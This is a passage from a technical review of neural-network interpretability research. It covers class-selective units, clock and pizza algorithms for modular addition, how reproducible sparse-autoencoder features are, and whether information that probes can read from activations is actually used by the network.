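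This is better evidence than the squirrel monkeys provide, because Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity and performance in the same networks. It also helps show that a structure can be used even if it isn't needed. Classifiers can do without selective units, yet Zhou and colleagues' network relied on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms. The two results come from different designs and different pictures, but they are compatible.

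### Where the class information went

The penalty applies to single units, so a network might avoid it by spreading the same information over several. Suppose one unit's mean response is 11 for cats and 9 for dogs, and another's is 9 for cats and 11 for dogs. Each has an index of only 0.1, but the direction "first unit up, second unit down" is clearly selective, because the first response minus the second averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs. A unit in the next layer can compute that difference with weights of 1 and −1.

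Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a rotation can turn units that each respond to one feature into units that respond to several, while the features' directions remain perpendicular and just as easy to tell apart. If the penalty merely caused such a rotation, the experiment would show only that class information need not line up with single units.

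Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. In one, they compared the activations of different networks using a statistic that ignores rotation and any other reversible linear mixing. If the penalty only rotated the activations, penalised networks should differ from ordinary ones no more than they differ from one another. They differed more at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18, so the penalty did more than rotate the activations. It may also have rotated some of the information.

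In the other, more direct test, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so selectivity declined in general and not just in single units. However, the best directions were always more selective than the units, and in the last two convolutional layers the maximum hardly changed with the penalty.

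In a ResNet, the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's responses, averaged over the picture. Those weights define a direction, and if the network recognises cats, responses along that direction are stronger for cats than for other things. The task therefore requires a selective direction in that layer, but not a selective unit.

In earlier layers the fall in selectivity may overstate the loss of information, because the index compares only mean responses. Imagine two units that are each either on (1) or off (0). For cats exactly one of them is on, and it is equally often either one. For dogs both are on or both are off, again equally often. Each unit averages 0.5 for both classes, and so any weighted sum of the two has the same mean for cats as for dogs. The index is zero in every direction. Yet the next layer can compute

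$$\max(0, h_1 - h_2) + \max(0, h_2 - h_1),$$

which is 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog. A layer can thus contain everything needed to tell the classes apart without being selective in the sense that the penalty measures. How far the penalised networks work like this is unknown.

Selectivity also seems to matter more in late layers than in early ones. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in only the last three layers, ResNet18 gained less than half a point at best and ResNet20 got worse. Penalising it in only the first three layers helped ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20.

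### Selective units early in training

A network might need selective units to learn but not once it is trained. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity while training ResNet-50, a larger network, on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). Over the next few epochs it fell quickly in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

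Ranadive and colleagues applied a much stronger penalty on class selectivity than Leavitt and Morcos had found most networks could tolerate, but only to the early and middle layers. When the penalty was on from the start, accuracy was lower for as long as it stayed on. When they introduced it after one or more epochs, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. They conclude that selective units help the network early in training, and that the ones left in the early and middle layers of the finished network are vestiges it no longer needs.

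Another possible explanation is that a strong penalty of any kind, applied at the start of training, outweighs what the network could learn from the images. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also did harm, which suggests that early training is easy to disrupt in either direction. A weak penalty from the start made little difference. One could distinguish between the explanations by applying an equally disruptive penalty that doesn't affect selectivity.

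The term "vestige" also fits class-selective units in only part of the network. In the fully trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group of layers.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work more often describes a unit as "monosemantic" if it responds to one recognisable thing, which need not be a class. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether such units help or hurt. It cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity was associated with greater capacity.

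The best case for a benefit comes from a simple numerical task. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on inputs from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. The inputs had no cluster labels. Depending on the activation function, about 10% to 42% of the active units specialised in one cluster, meaning that their weights aligned with it and more than half of their activity came from it.

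Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, as the number of clusters grows, networks of this kind can learn from far fewer examples than methods that look for one small set of directions shared by all the clusters. They did not compare these networks with similar ones that a penalty had kept from specialising, so their result is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units that behave alike in independently trained models, covering language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion. A model with ten times as many units has only about three to five times as many of these shared units, so their proportion falls. The shared units seem to become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain mixed in what they respond to.

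One shared unit in a language model responded to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used only its activation to pick JavaScript out of code in several programming languages, and scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The result shows how much can be decoded from a single unit, but it is not evidence that the model uses the unit, because they did not remove it.

Other studies have removed units, usually in groups. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each unit in ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer, then grouped units that tended to have these effects together. These groups matched classes better than single units did. Removing the 2% of units most involved in recognising black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on those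 spiders and left other classes largely intact.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), an audio study, also found effects on particular classes. Removing 26 units specific to classical music and jazz affected those genres more clearly than removing random units did, but accuracy on country and pop rose. Such gains and losses can cancel out in an overall score, as they partly did in Zhou and colleagues' networks.

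A group's influence can change while the selectivity of single units does not. Patching a class's most active units had a larger effect in Ranka and colleagues' networks trained with the spatial penalty than in those trained without it. But the units' average class selectivity, on a different measure that also runs from 0 to 1, was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, a difference well within chance.

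## Networks that do the same task with different circuits

A network can lack a structure because of a training penalty or by chance. Chance is closer to how some squirrel monkeys came to lack stripes. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines them. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds can reach the same accuracy with different circuits. Small design changes can have the same effect.

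### Two ways to add on a clock face

On a clock face, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 59. Many networks learned to place the numbers on a circle, with the number $a$ at angle $wa$. On an ordinary clock face, $w$ is 30°. In the networks, $w$ can be any whole multiple of 360°/59, and one network usually has several circles with different values of $w$.

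The "clock" solution, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. The network starts with the coordinates of the two numbers, so it has to multiply them:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and similarly for the sine. It then compares the resulting point with the position of each possible answer $c$, which gives $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

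The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

The "pizza" solution takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which requires no multiplication. On the clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so their midpoint is at 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is at 30°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock have their midpoints on this line. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, like slices of a pizza.

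To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network doubles the angle. Twice 210° is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, and twice 30° is also 60°, where 2 sits on the clock. Units that replace negative sums with zero can do this approximately, because they can compute absolute values and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ becomes

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

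The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every $c$, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero. For three sums that all equal 2 on a clock face, the scores are:

| Sum | Clock, score for 2 | Clock, score for 3 | Pizza, score for 2 | Pizza, score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
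| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but two numbers 29 apart are nearly opposite, and their factor is only 0.03 when $w$ is 360°/59. On a second circle with $w$ twice as large, their factor is almost 1. A network that adds the scores from several circles can therefore get every sum right.

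### How to tell a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which can only add or average the two positions. They concluded that the ordinary network used the clock algorithm and the constant-attention network used the pizza algorithm.

The score of the correct answer should depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in a pizza but not in a clock. Zhong and colleagues divided the typical spread of this score among sums with the same $a-b$ by its spread over all sums. The ratio is near 0 if the distance explains almost all of the variation and near 1 if it explains almost none. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

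They also calculated how a small change in either number's position would affect the scores. In a pizza network only the midpoint matters, so moving $a$ has the same effect as moving $b$. A clock network multiplies the positions, so the effect of moving $a$ depends on where $b$ is. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

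Finally, they removed everything but one circle from the constant-attention network's representation of the numbers. Accuracy fell to 33%, and it was zero at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores. The clock formula accounted for 75%, which would have looked like decent support without the pizza formula for comparison.

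The constant-attention network also had three circles that it barely used. With only its three main circles, it still got more than 90% of the sums right, but with only the other three it got 17%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles helped with near-opposite numbers early in training and lost most of their influence later. These circles were still plainly visible in the network's representation of the numbers, so they were present in the sense used here.

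To find out what favours each solution, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in different proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly learned the pizza and those with a lot mostly learned the clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock. Their explanation is that attention makes multiplication possible, while the rest of the network is better at absolute values and gains more from extra width. Some networks near the boundary may run a clock on one circle and a pizza on another, like the squirrel monkey with stripes in only part of its cortex.

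These two solutions cover only some of the networks. Of the one-layer networks, 34% arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis.

### Are they really different?

Two later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat them as versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, the remainders from a few divisions can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and the circles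 together identify it. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in both clocks and pizzas.

A second paper makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the supposed clock networks also learn the pizza. They start from the finding that a typical unit in the layer after attention receives the input

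$$\cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R) = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)+\phi_L-\phi_R}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)+\phi_L+\phi_R}{2}\right),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed angles that the unit has learned. If the two angles are equal, the first factor on the right is the pizza's factor, apart from its sign. All such units then receive almost no input when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, and together their inputs depend only on the midpoint.

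Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With either constant or ordinary attention, most units had nearly equal angles. They also examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the clock and pizza networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of units with the same $w$, as expected if only the midpoint mattered. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

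Their own results still show some difference between the two designs. A few units in the ordinary-attention networks also respond to $a+b$ directly, as they would if the network multiplied the positions. The two designs also differ on the measure based on moving $a$ and $b$, by a statistical distance of 0.77. However, on that measure the constant-attention networks are even further (1.27) from a simpler design that just adds the positions, so it evidently reflects more than the choice between clock and pizza. The ordinary-attention networks seem to use mostly the pizza method and, to a small extent, the clock method.

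One design produced a clearly different result. It passes on the two positions side by side instead of adding them, and its units learn unrelated values of $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$. Each unit's input therefore fades at a different distance between $a$ and $b$, so no pair of numbers leaves the whole group without input. These inputs take four dimensions to describe rather than two, and they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

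### What a correct pizza proves

If Zhong and colleagues are right, a pizza network that computes every sum correctly proves that the clock is not needed for addition modulo 59. There are only $59^2 = 3481$ possible sums, so a researcher can check them all. But the pizza network is not evidence about whether the clock network uses its clock. To learn that, researchers need to experiment on the clock network itself. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the clock network's representation of the numbers to three circles, it still got every sum right, so those circles are enough for the task. Later work disputes whether the network multiplies the positions on them.

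If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the clock is still not needed for addition, but there may be no trained network that contains it, and so none in which to test whether it is used. A network doesn't need to depend on the midpoint either, as the pizza does, because networks that keep the two positions side by side also learn to add.

The conclusion therefore depends on how broadly one describes the circuit. Some networks lack the clock and others lack the pizza, but perhaps every network has McCracken and colleagues' general method. That wouldn't show that the general method is needed, since someone could still find or build a network without it. Zhong and colleagues' networks with lines and curves would be a good place to look.

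### One network, many sparse autoencoders

In larger models, researchers often compare features found by sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder has its own random seed, so two of them can find different features in the same network. To measure this effect, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the autoencoder's seed.

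Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that adds it back when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders separately by each direction, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Both autoencoders in each pair used the same language model, so all of this variation came from the autoencoders.

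With nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other autoencoders, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would be missing from all eight. Some features therefore recur much more reliably than others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same split with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5% of runs. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, a smaller autoencoder and a looser matching rule that compared only the reconstruction directions.

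The type of autoencoder also made a large difference. The main experiment used one that keeps only the 64 most active features at each token. An older type, which penalises the total activity of its features, left fewer than 1% of features unstable on the same GPT-2 layer but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The 2025 paper *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports that in very small autoencoders, with just 15 features, an average of 93% of features matched between seeds.

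Rare features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different autoencoders lie in much the same region of the activation space, although their individual directions differ. Suppose part of a network's activity varies in three dimensions, with no special direction. One autoencoder might describe it with three perpendicular axes. Another might learn the direction midway between them, whose cosine with each axis is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. A cosine threshold of 0.7 would count that direction as unmatched, even though the three axes together describe it exactly.

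However, the unstable features matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructed activations and inserted the result into GPT-2. Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those are active.

They also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but verbal descriptions of them could still predict well when they would be active. Shi and colleagues cite a related result, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. A description that predicts well is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to the network. Recurrence across autoencoders is better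 evidence, but all 96 could share a bias, and a feature that recurs in every one might still not affect the model's output.

### Many networks, one tool

Researchers have to retrain a network to find out how much networks themselves vary. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used nine versions of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another version's activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation. After McCann rotated the second network's activations to line up with the first's, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99% of the variance, almost as much as in its own network.

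Rotating a network's activations can leave its computation unchanged, as reordering its units does, provided that the weights that read and write the activations are rotated to match. So networks that look unrelated may have much more in common than a comparison of their raw activations shows. Variance is a coarse measure of similarity, though, because a few high-variance directions can account for most of the total.

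Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this one. Before any rotation, 98% of features had a counterpart in the other network's autoencoder with a cosine above 0.5. If the two networks differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best accidental match among several thousand features should have a cosine of only about 0.2. The matches could be this close because the autoencoders started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed inflated the matches in another study.

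The results of circuit-finding methods also vary from run to run. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which one method returned substantially different circuits from the same data. The paper's own procedure, which combines many partial runs on an image classifier, was much more consistent. Across 40 seeds, the parts shared by any two circuits for the same class made up more than 95% of all the parts in the two circuits.

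A comparison between networks therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs on one network. If two runs on the same network share 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two networks is not evidence that the networks differ.

### Attention heads in the Pythia models

The Pythia models are especially useful here because their developers released nine extra training runs for several model sizes, each run with its own seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, for attention heads that mostly attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every size, though they appeared slightly earlier and became more sharply focused in the larger models.

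The location of these heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest of them formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer matters because later layers can use only what earlier ones have produced. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute, so these results show that the heads are present but not whether the model uses them.

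Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did test whether language models use particular attention heads to interpret ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They identified heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it and whose attention developed along with the model's ability to separate the two meanings. Ablating these heads reduced that ability, particularly in the 14-million-weight model. That model's heads were sensitive to the position of the disambiguating word, and few kept attending to it when other words came in between. Several heads in the 410-million-weight model were more flexible. As with single units in image classifiers, ablation may have had a smaller effect in the larger model only because other heads do the same job.

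*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares model sizes by counting heads with an identifiable specialised job. The share was 18.8% in Pythia 160M and 16.9% in Pythia 410M. However, the researchers classified only the 30 highest-ranked of 144 heads in the smaller model and the top 80 of 384 in the larger, which capped both shares at 20.8%. A cutoff taken from the ranking itself is better evidence, and it fell at 16.0% of heads in the smaller model and 18.2% in the larger.

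### Many individuals, fully visible

Networks avoid several problems that made the monkey evidence hard to interpret. The monkeys may have been related, but networks trained with different random seeds are independent draws from one training procedure, and researchers can train as many as their computing resources allow.

If 703 networks all had a certain structure, the calculation used for the squirrel monkeys would give a 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/703} \approx 0.4\%$ on the share of networks without it. With nine networks, the usual number for a Pythia size, the bound is 28%, so nine seeds can miss a fairly common alternative. Neither bound applies to networks with a different design or different training data, as illustrated by the effect of changing the attention in Zhong and colleagues' networks.

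A researcher can inspect every weight and activation of a network, copy it, and try several methods on the copies, whereas experimenters can stain a monkey's cortex only after the monkey dies. But researchers who can see the whole network may still not recognise the structure. Zhong and colleagues' networks were open to inspection for more than two years before Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the pizza's geometry in one of the clock networks.

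The greatest advantage of networks is that researchers can easily examine structure and behaviour in the same individual, which nobody has done for stripes and depth vision in a squirrel monkey. But they do have to measure the behaviour. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged sharply. Larger models later became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. Two small Pythia models with different heads may therefore also behave differently, in which case they would not show that either set of heads is dispensable.

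If one network lacks a circuit and performs equally well, the circuit isn't needed for the task. To find out how many networks use the circuit, researchers have to intervene in each one. For the ambiguous words, a researcher could find the relevant heads in all nine extra runs of Pythia 410M, ablate them in each, and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads. If the damage were large in six runs and negligible in three, the heads would not be needed in general, but six of the nine models would still depend on them. The other three would need further tests, in case other heads had taken over for the ablated ones.

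## Information that can be read from a network, and whether the network uses it

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about some property of the input, but not that the network uses it. Researchers often took a successful probe as a sign of use, and in 2020 two groups tested this assumption. One trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, and the other removed information about properties from a network's activations to see whether its output changed.

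### Networks with no use for tense

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks on about 70,000 pairs, all with both main verbs in the past tense. Tense cannot help with these pairs because it is the same in every sentence. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, the probe did at most two percentage points better.

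The control was slightly imperfect, because some present-tense sentences probably got into the training data. A program labelled the tenses, and Ravichander and colleagues found that its labels matched the ones used for probing on only 89% of sentences. But if the networks had learned about tense because it helped with the task, making tense nearly useless for the task should have lowered the probe's accuracy by more than two points.

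Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with. Another system had learned these vectors from a large body of text, and they already distinguish "walks" from "walked". When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%. Because training only corrects wrong answers, useless information that does no harm can stay in the activations.

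In brains too, experimenters can decode information that behaviour does not depend on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took the more direct approach of removing the property. They studied BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in hidden words. They erased one grammatical property from the activations of its last layer, then had BERT's final step predict each word from what was left.

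The erasing step makes use of the probe itself. Suppose a linear probe gives an activation vector $h$ the score $w \cdot h$, where a high score means "plural". Subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ gives

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w,$$

and the score of $h'$ is zero whatever $h$ was. With $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, for example, $h'$ is $(1, -1)$. This probe can no longer tell singular from plural, but a second probe may find another direction in which they differ. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its directions as well, and continued until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common value.

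Removing many directions damages a network regardless of what information they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's last layer has 768 dimensions, and BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any directions were removed.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasing | Words predicted after erasing | Words predicted after random removal |
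|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 kinds) | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (45 kinds) | 585 | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% | 94% | 94% |

The results for part of speech are good evidence that the network uses this information. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only four or five. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because erasing them removed almost the whole space, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

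A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. But BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment, so the task was close to copying. When the researchers hid the word, BERT got 57.7% right with nothing erased. Erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and erasing phrase starts by 0.8, while the random controls lowered it by 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. So the last layer seems to make a little use of phrase boundaries when it has to work from context. Earlier layers may use them more, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

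They also found almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it mattered. But with six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this result is weak evidence either way. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation.

### All of the property and nothing else

An erasing experiment can mislead if it removes too little or too much. If some of the property survives, the network may go on using it, and a researcher will wrongly conclude that the property doesn't matter. If other information is erased along with the property, the network may fail because it lacks that information, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the property does matter.

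The second mistake is easy to make because properties of language often occur together. Plural subjects often follow words like "many", so a probe for plural can learn to rely partly on traces of "many". Erasing the probe's direction then also erases some of those traces. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes put weight on features other than the intended one even in a setting designed to be as favourable as possible.

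Elazar and colleagues checked whether erasing a property had also removed other information by giving the property back as an extra input and retraining the final step. With the 12 parts of speech restored, accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, higher than the original 94% because the retraining itself helped. With grammatical relations restored, it reached only 74%, so the erasing had removed something else too. The check may miss some unrelated losses because the retrained final step may learn to make up for them.

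*LEACE* (2023) describes a later method, a formula that removes in one step everything a linear probe could use to predict a property. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), no other eraser of its general type achieves this with a smaller average squared change to the activations. For a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction (after a rescaling of the activations), whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 36 to erase information about where phrases start.

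The guarantee covers only linear reading. In the earlier example of two units that distinguish cats from dogs only in combination, a linear eraser would remove nothing, although the next layer could separate the animals perfectly.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well interventions meet both demands, which they call completeness (how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes anything else). They gave BERT sentences with a hidden verb, such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so the target was the grammatical number of the subject, and the property to leave alone was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". They then evaluated the altered activations with separate probes, trained on sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns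 were unrelated.

If completeness is $C$ and selectivity is $S$, both between 0 and 1, their combined score is

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

An eraser with $C = 0.9$ and $S = 0.5$ scores 0.64, and one that leaves the target untouched scores 0 however selective it is. Canby and colleagues found that methods with a higher $C$ tended to have a lower $S$, and that no method was reliable in every layer. Methods that replaced "singular" with "plural" were much more reliable than methods that tried to remove number entirely. One possible reason is that the subjects in BERT's training text always have a number, so erased activations are unlike any that occurred in training. The study also used probes to measure the results, so it would have missed any information that those probes could not read.

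### A network that counts objects

Patching does not require isolating a property, because it copies a whole activation from one input to another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared patching with probing in a small vision transformer. Such a network cuts a picture into squares and gives each square its own position, as a language model does with each word. One extra position, the CLS token, belongs to no square. Attention moves information between positions, and the classifier takes its answer from the CLS token after the last of the 12 layers.

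Each of the 1,000 pictures contained between one and ten black objects, with 100 pictures for each count. Each object was a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three, and all other patches were empty. The network learned to count the objects correctly in every picture, including the quarter kept for testing.

For the patching experiments, Huang and Chang took a picture of a square and a rectangle and made a copy without the rectangle. The network answered 2 for the original and 1 for the copy. They then copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time. In early layers, copying the rectangle's activations into the one-object run changed its answer to 2, as expected.

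The result for the square was more surprising, because the square was in both pictures and copying its activation should not add an object. Yet in the middle layers, copying it from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. By that depth, the square's activation evidently contained information about the rest of the picture.

| Layers | Count readable at an object's patches | Patching an object found in both pictures | Count readable at the CLS token | Patching the CLS token |
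|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | poorly | no change | poorly | no change |
| Middle | increasingly, but not precisely | changes the answer | above 90% | no change |
| Final | above 90% | no change | above 90% | changes the answer |

The two methods disagree in the middle and final layers. A researcher who used only a probe would conclude that the final-layer object patches matter much more for counting than the middle-layer ones.

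After the last layer, the object patches cannot affect the output, because the classifier takes only the CLS token as input and no attention step remains to move information there. The count at those patches is therefore a by-product, at least for this task. In the layers just before, attention could still move the count from the object patches to the CLS token, so the lack of an effect there is a finding about what this network learned.

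The low readings in the middle layers need more care, because the probe and the patching experiment set different tests. The probe had to choose among ten counts, while patching only had to tip the balance between 1 and 2. Imagine an activation that reveals whether there is one object or more than one, and nothing else. A probe could get every one-object picture right and would have to guess among nine counts for the rest, so its accuracy would be

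$$\tfrac{1}{10} \times 1 + \tfrac{9}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 20\%.$$

The activation contains enough information to change a 1 into a 2, even though the probe's reading looks poor. Results from pictures with more objects are consistent with the activation holding partial information about the count. When Huang and Chang took the rectangle's activation from a four-object picture and put it into a picture of the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 in some middle layers but never to 4. A fairer comparison would train a probe to separate only the two counts used in the patching experiment. The probes also had only about 750 examples for activations with 768 dimensions, which may have made a faint signal harder to find.

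The CLS token shows the opposite mismatch in the middle layers, where its count is readable but patching it changes nothing. The network might ignore that count, or later layers might keep adding information from the objects actually in the picture, which then outweighs the patched count. Patching the CLS token and the objects together, and comparing the result with patching the objects alone, would help separate these possibilities.

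Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, all from one network. Patching can also mislead, partly because it creates combinations of activations that no ordinary picture would produce.

### Which features carry a truth probe

Probes can be used to detect when a language model gives an answer that its own activations mark as false. Such a probe may fail when circumstances change if it only picks up something that accompanies the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that activations can predict whether a model will refuse a request without affecting the refusal, because something in an earlier layer may influence both.

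In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a larger relative of the Gemma model described earlier. The probe is a single direction $w$ in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers showed the model factual statements, instructed it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it scored "True" or "False" higher.

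A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features breaks the probe's score into parts. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, then

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The first used alignment, the size of $w \cdot d_i$. The second used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, though chance would have given fewer.

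They then removed 16 features that ranked highly in both lists, which changed 13% of the answers. Removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the removals had not simply broken it.

Comparing 27% with 6% exaggerates the difference. In five repeats with 23 features in each set, the averages were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. So the model uses probe-only features, but weakly. They have roughly half the effect of shared features, or somewhat more, and several times the effect of random ones.

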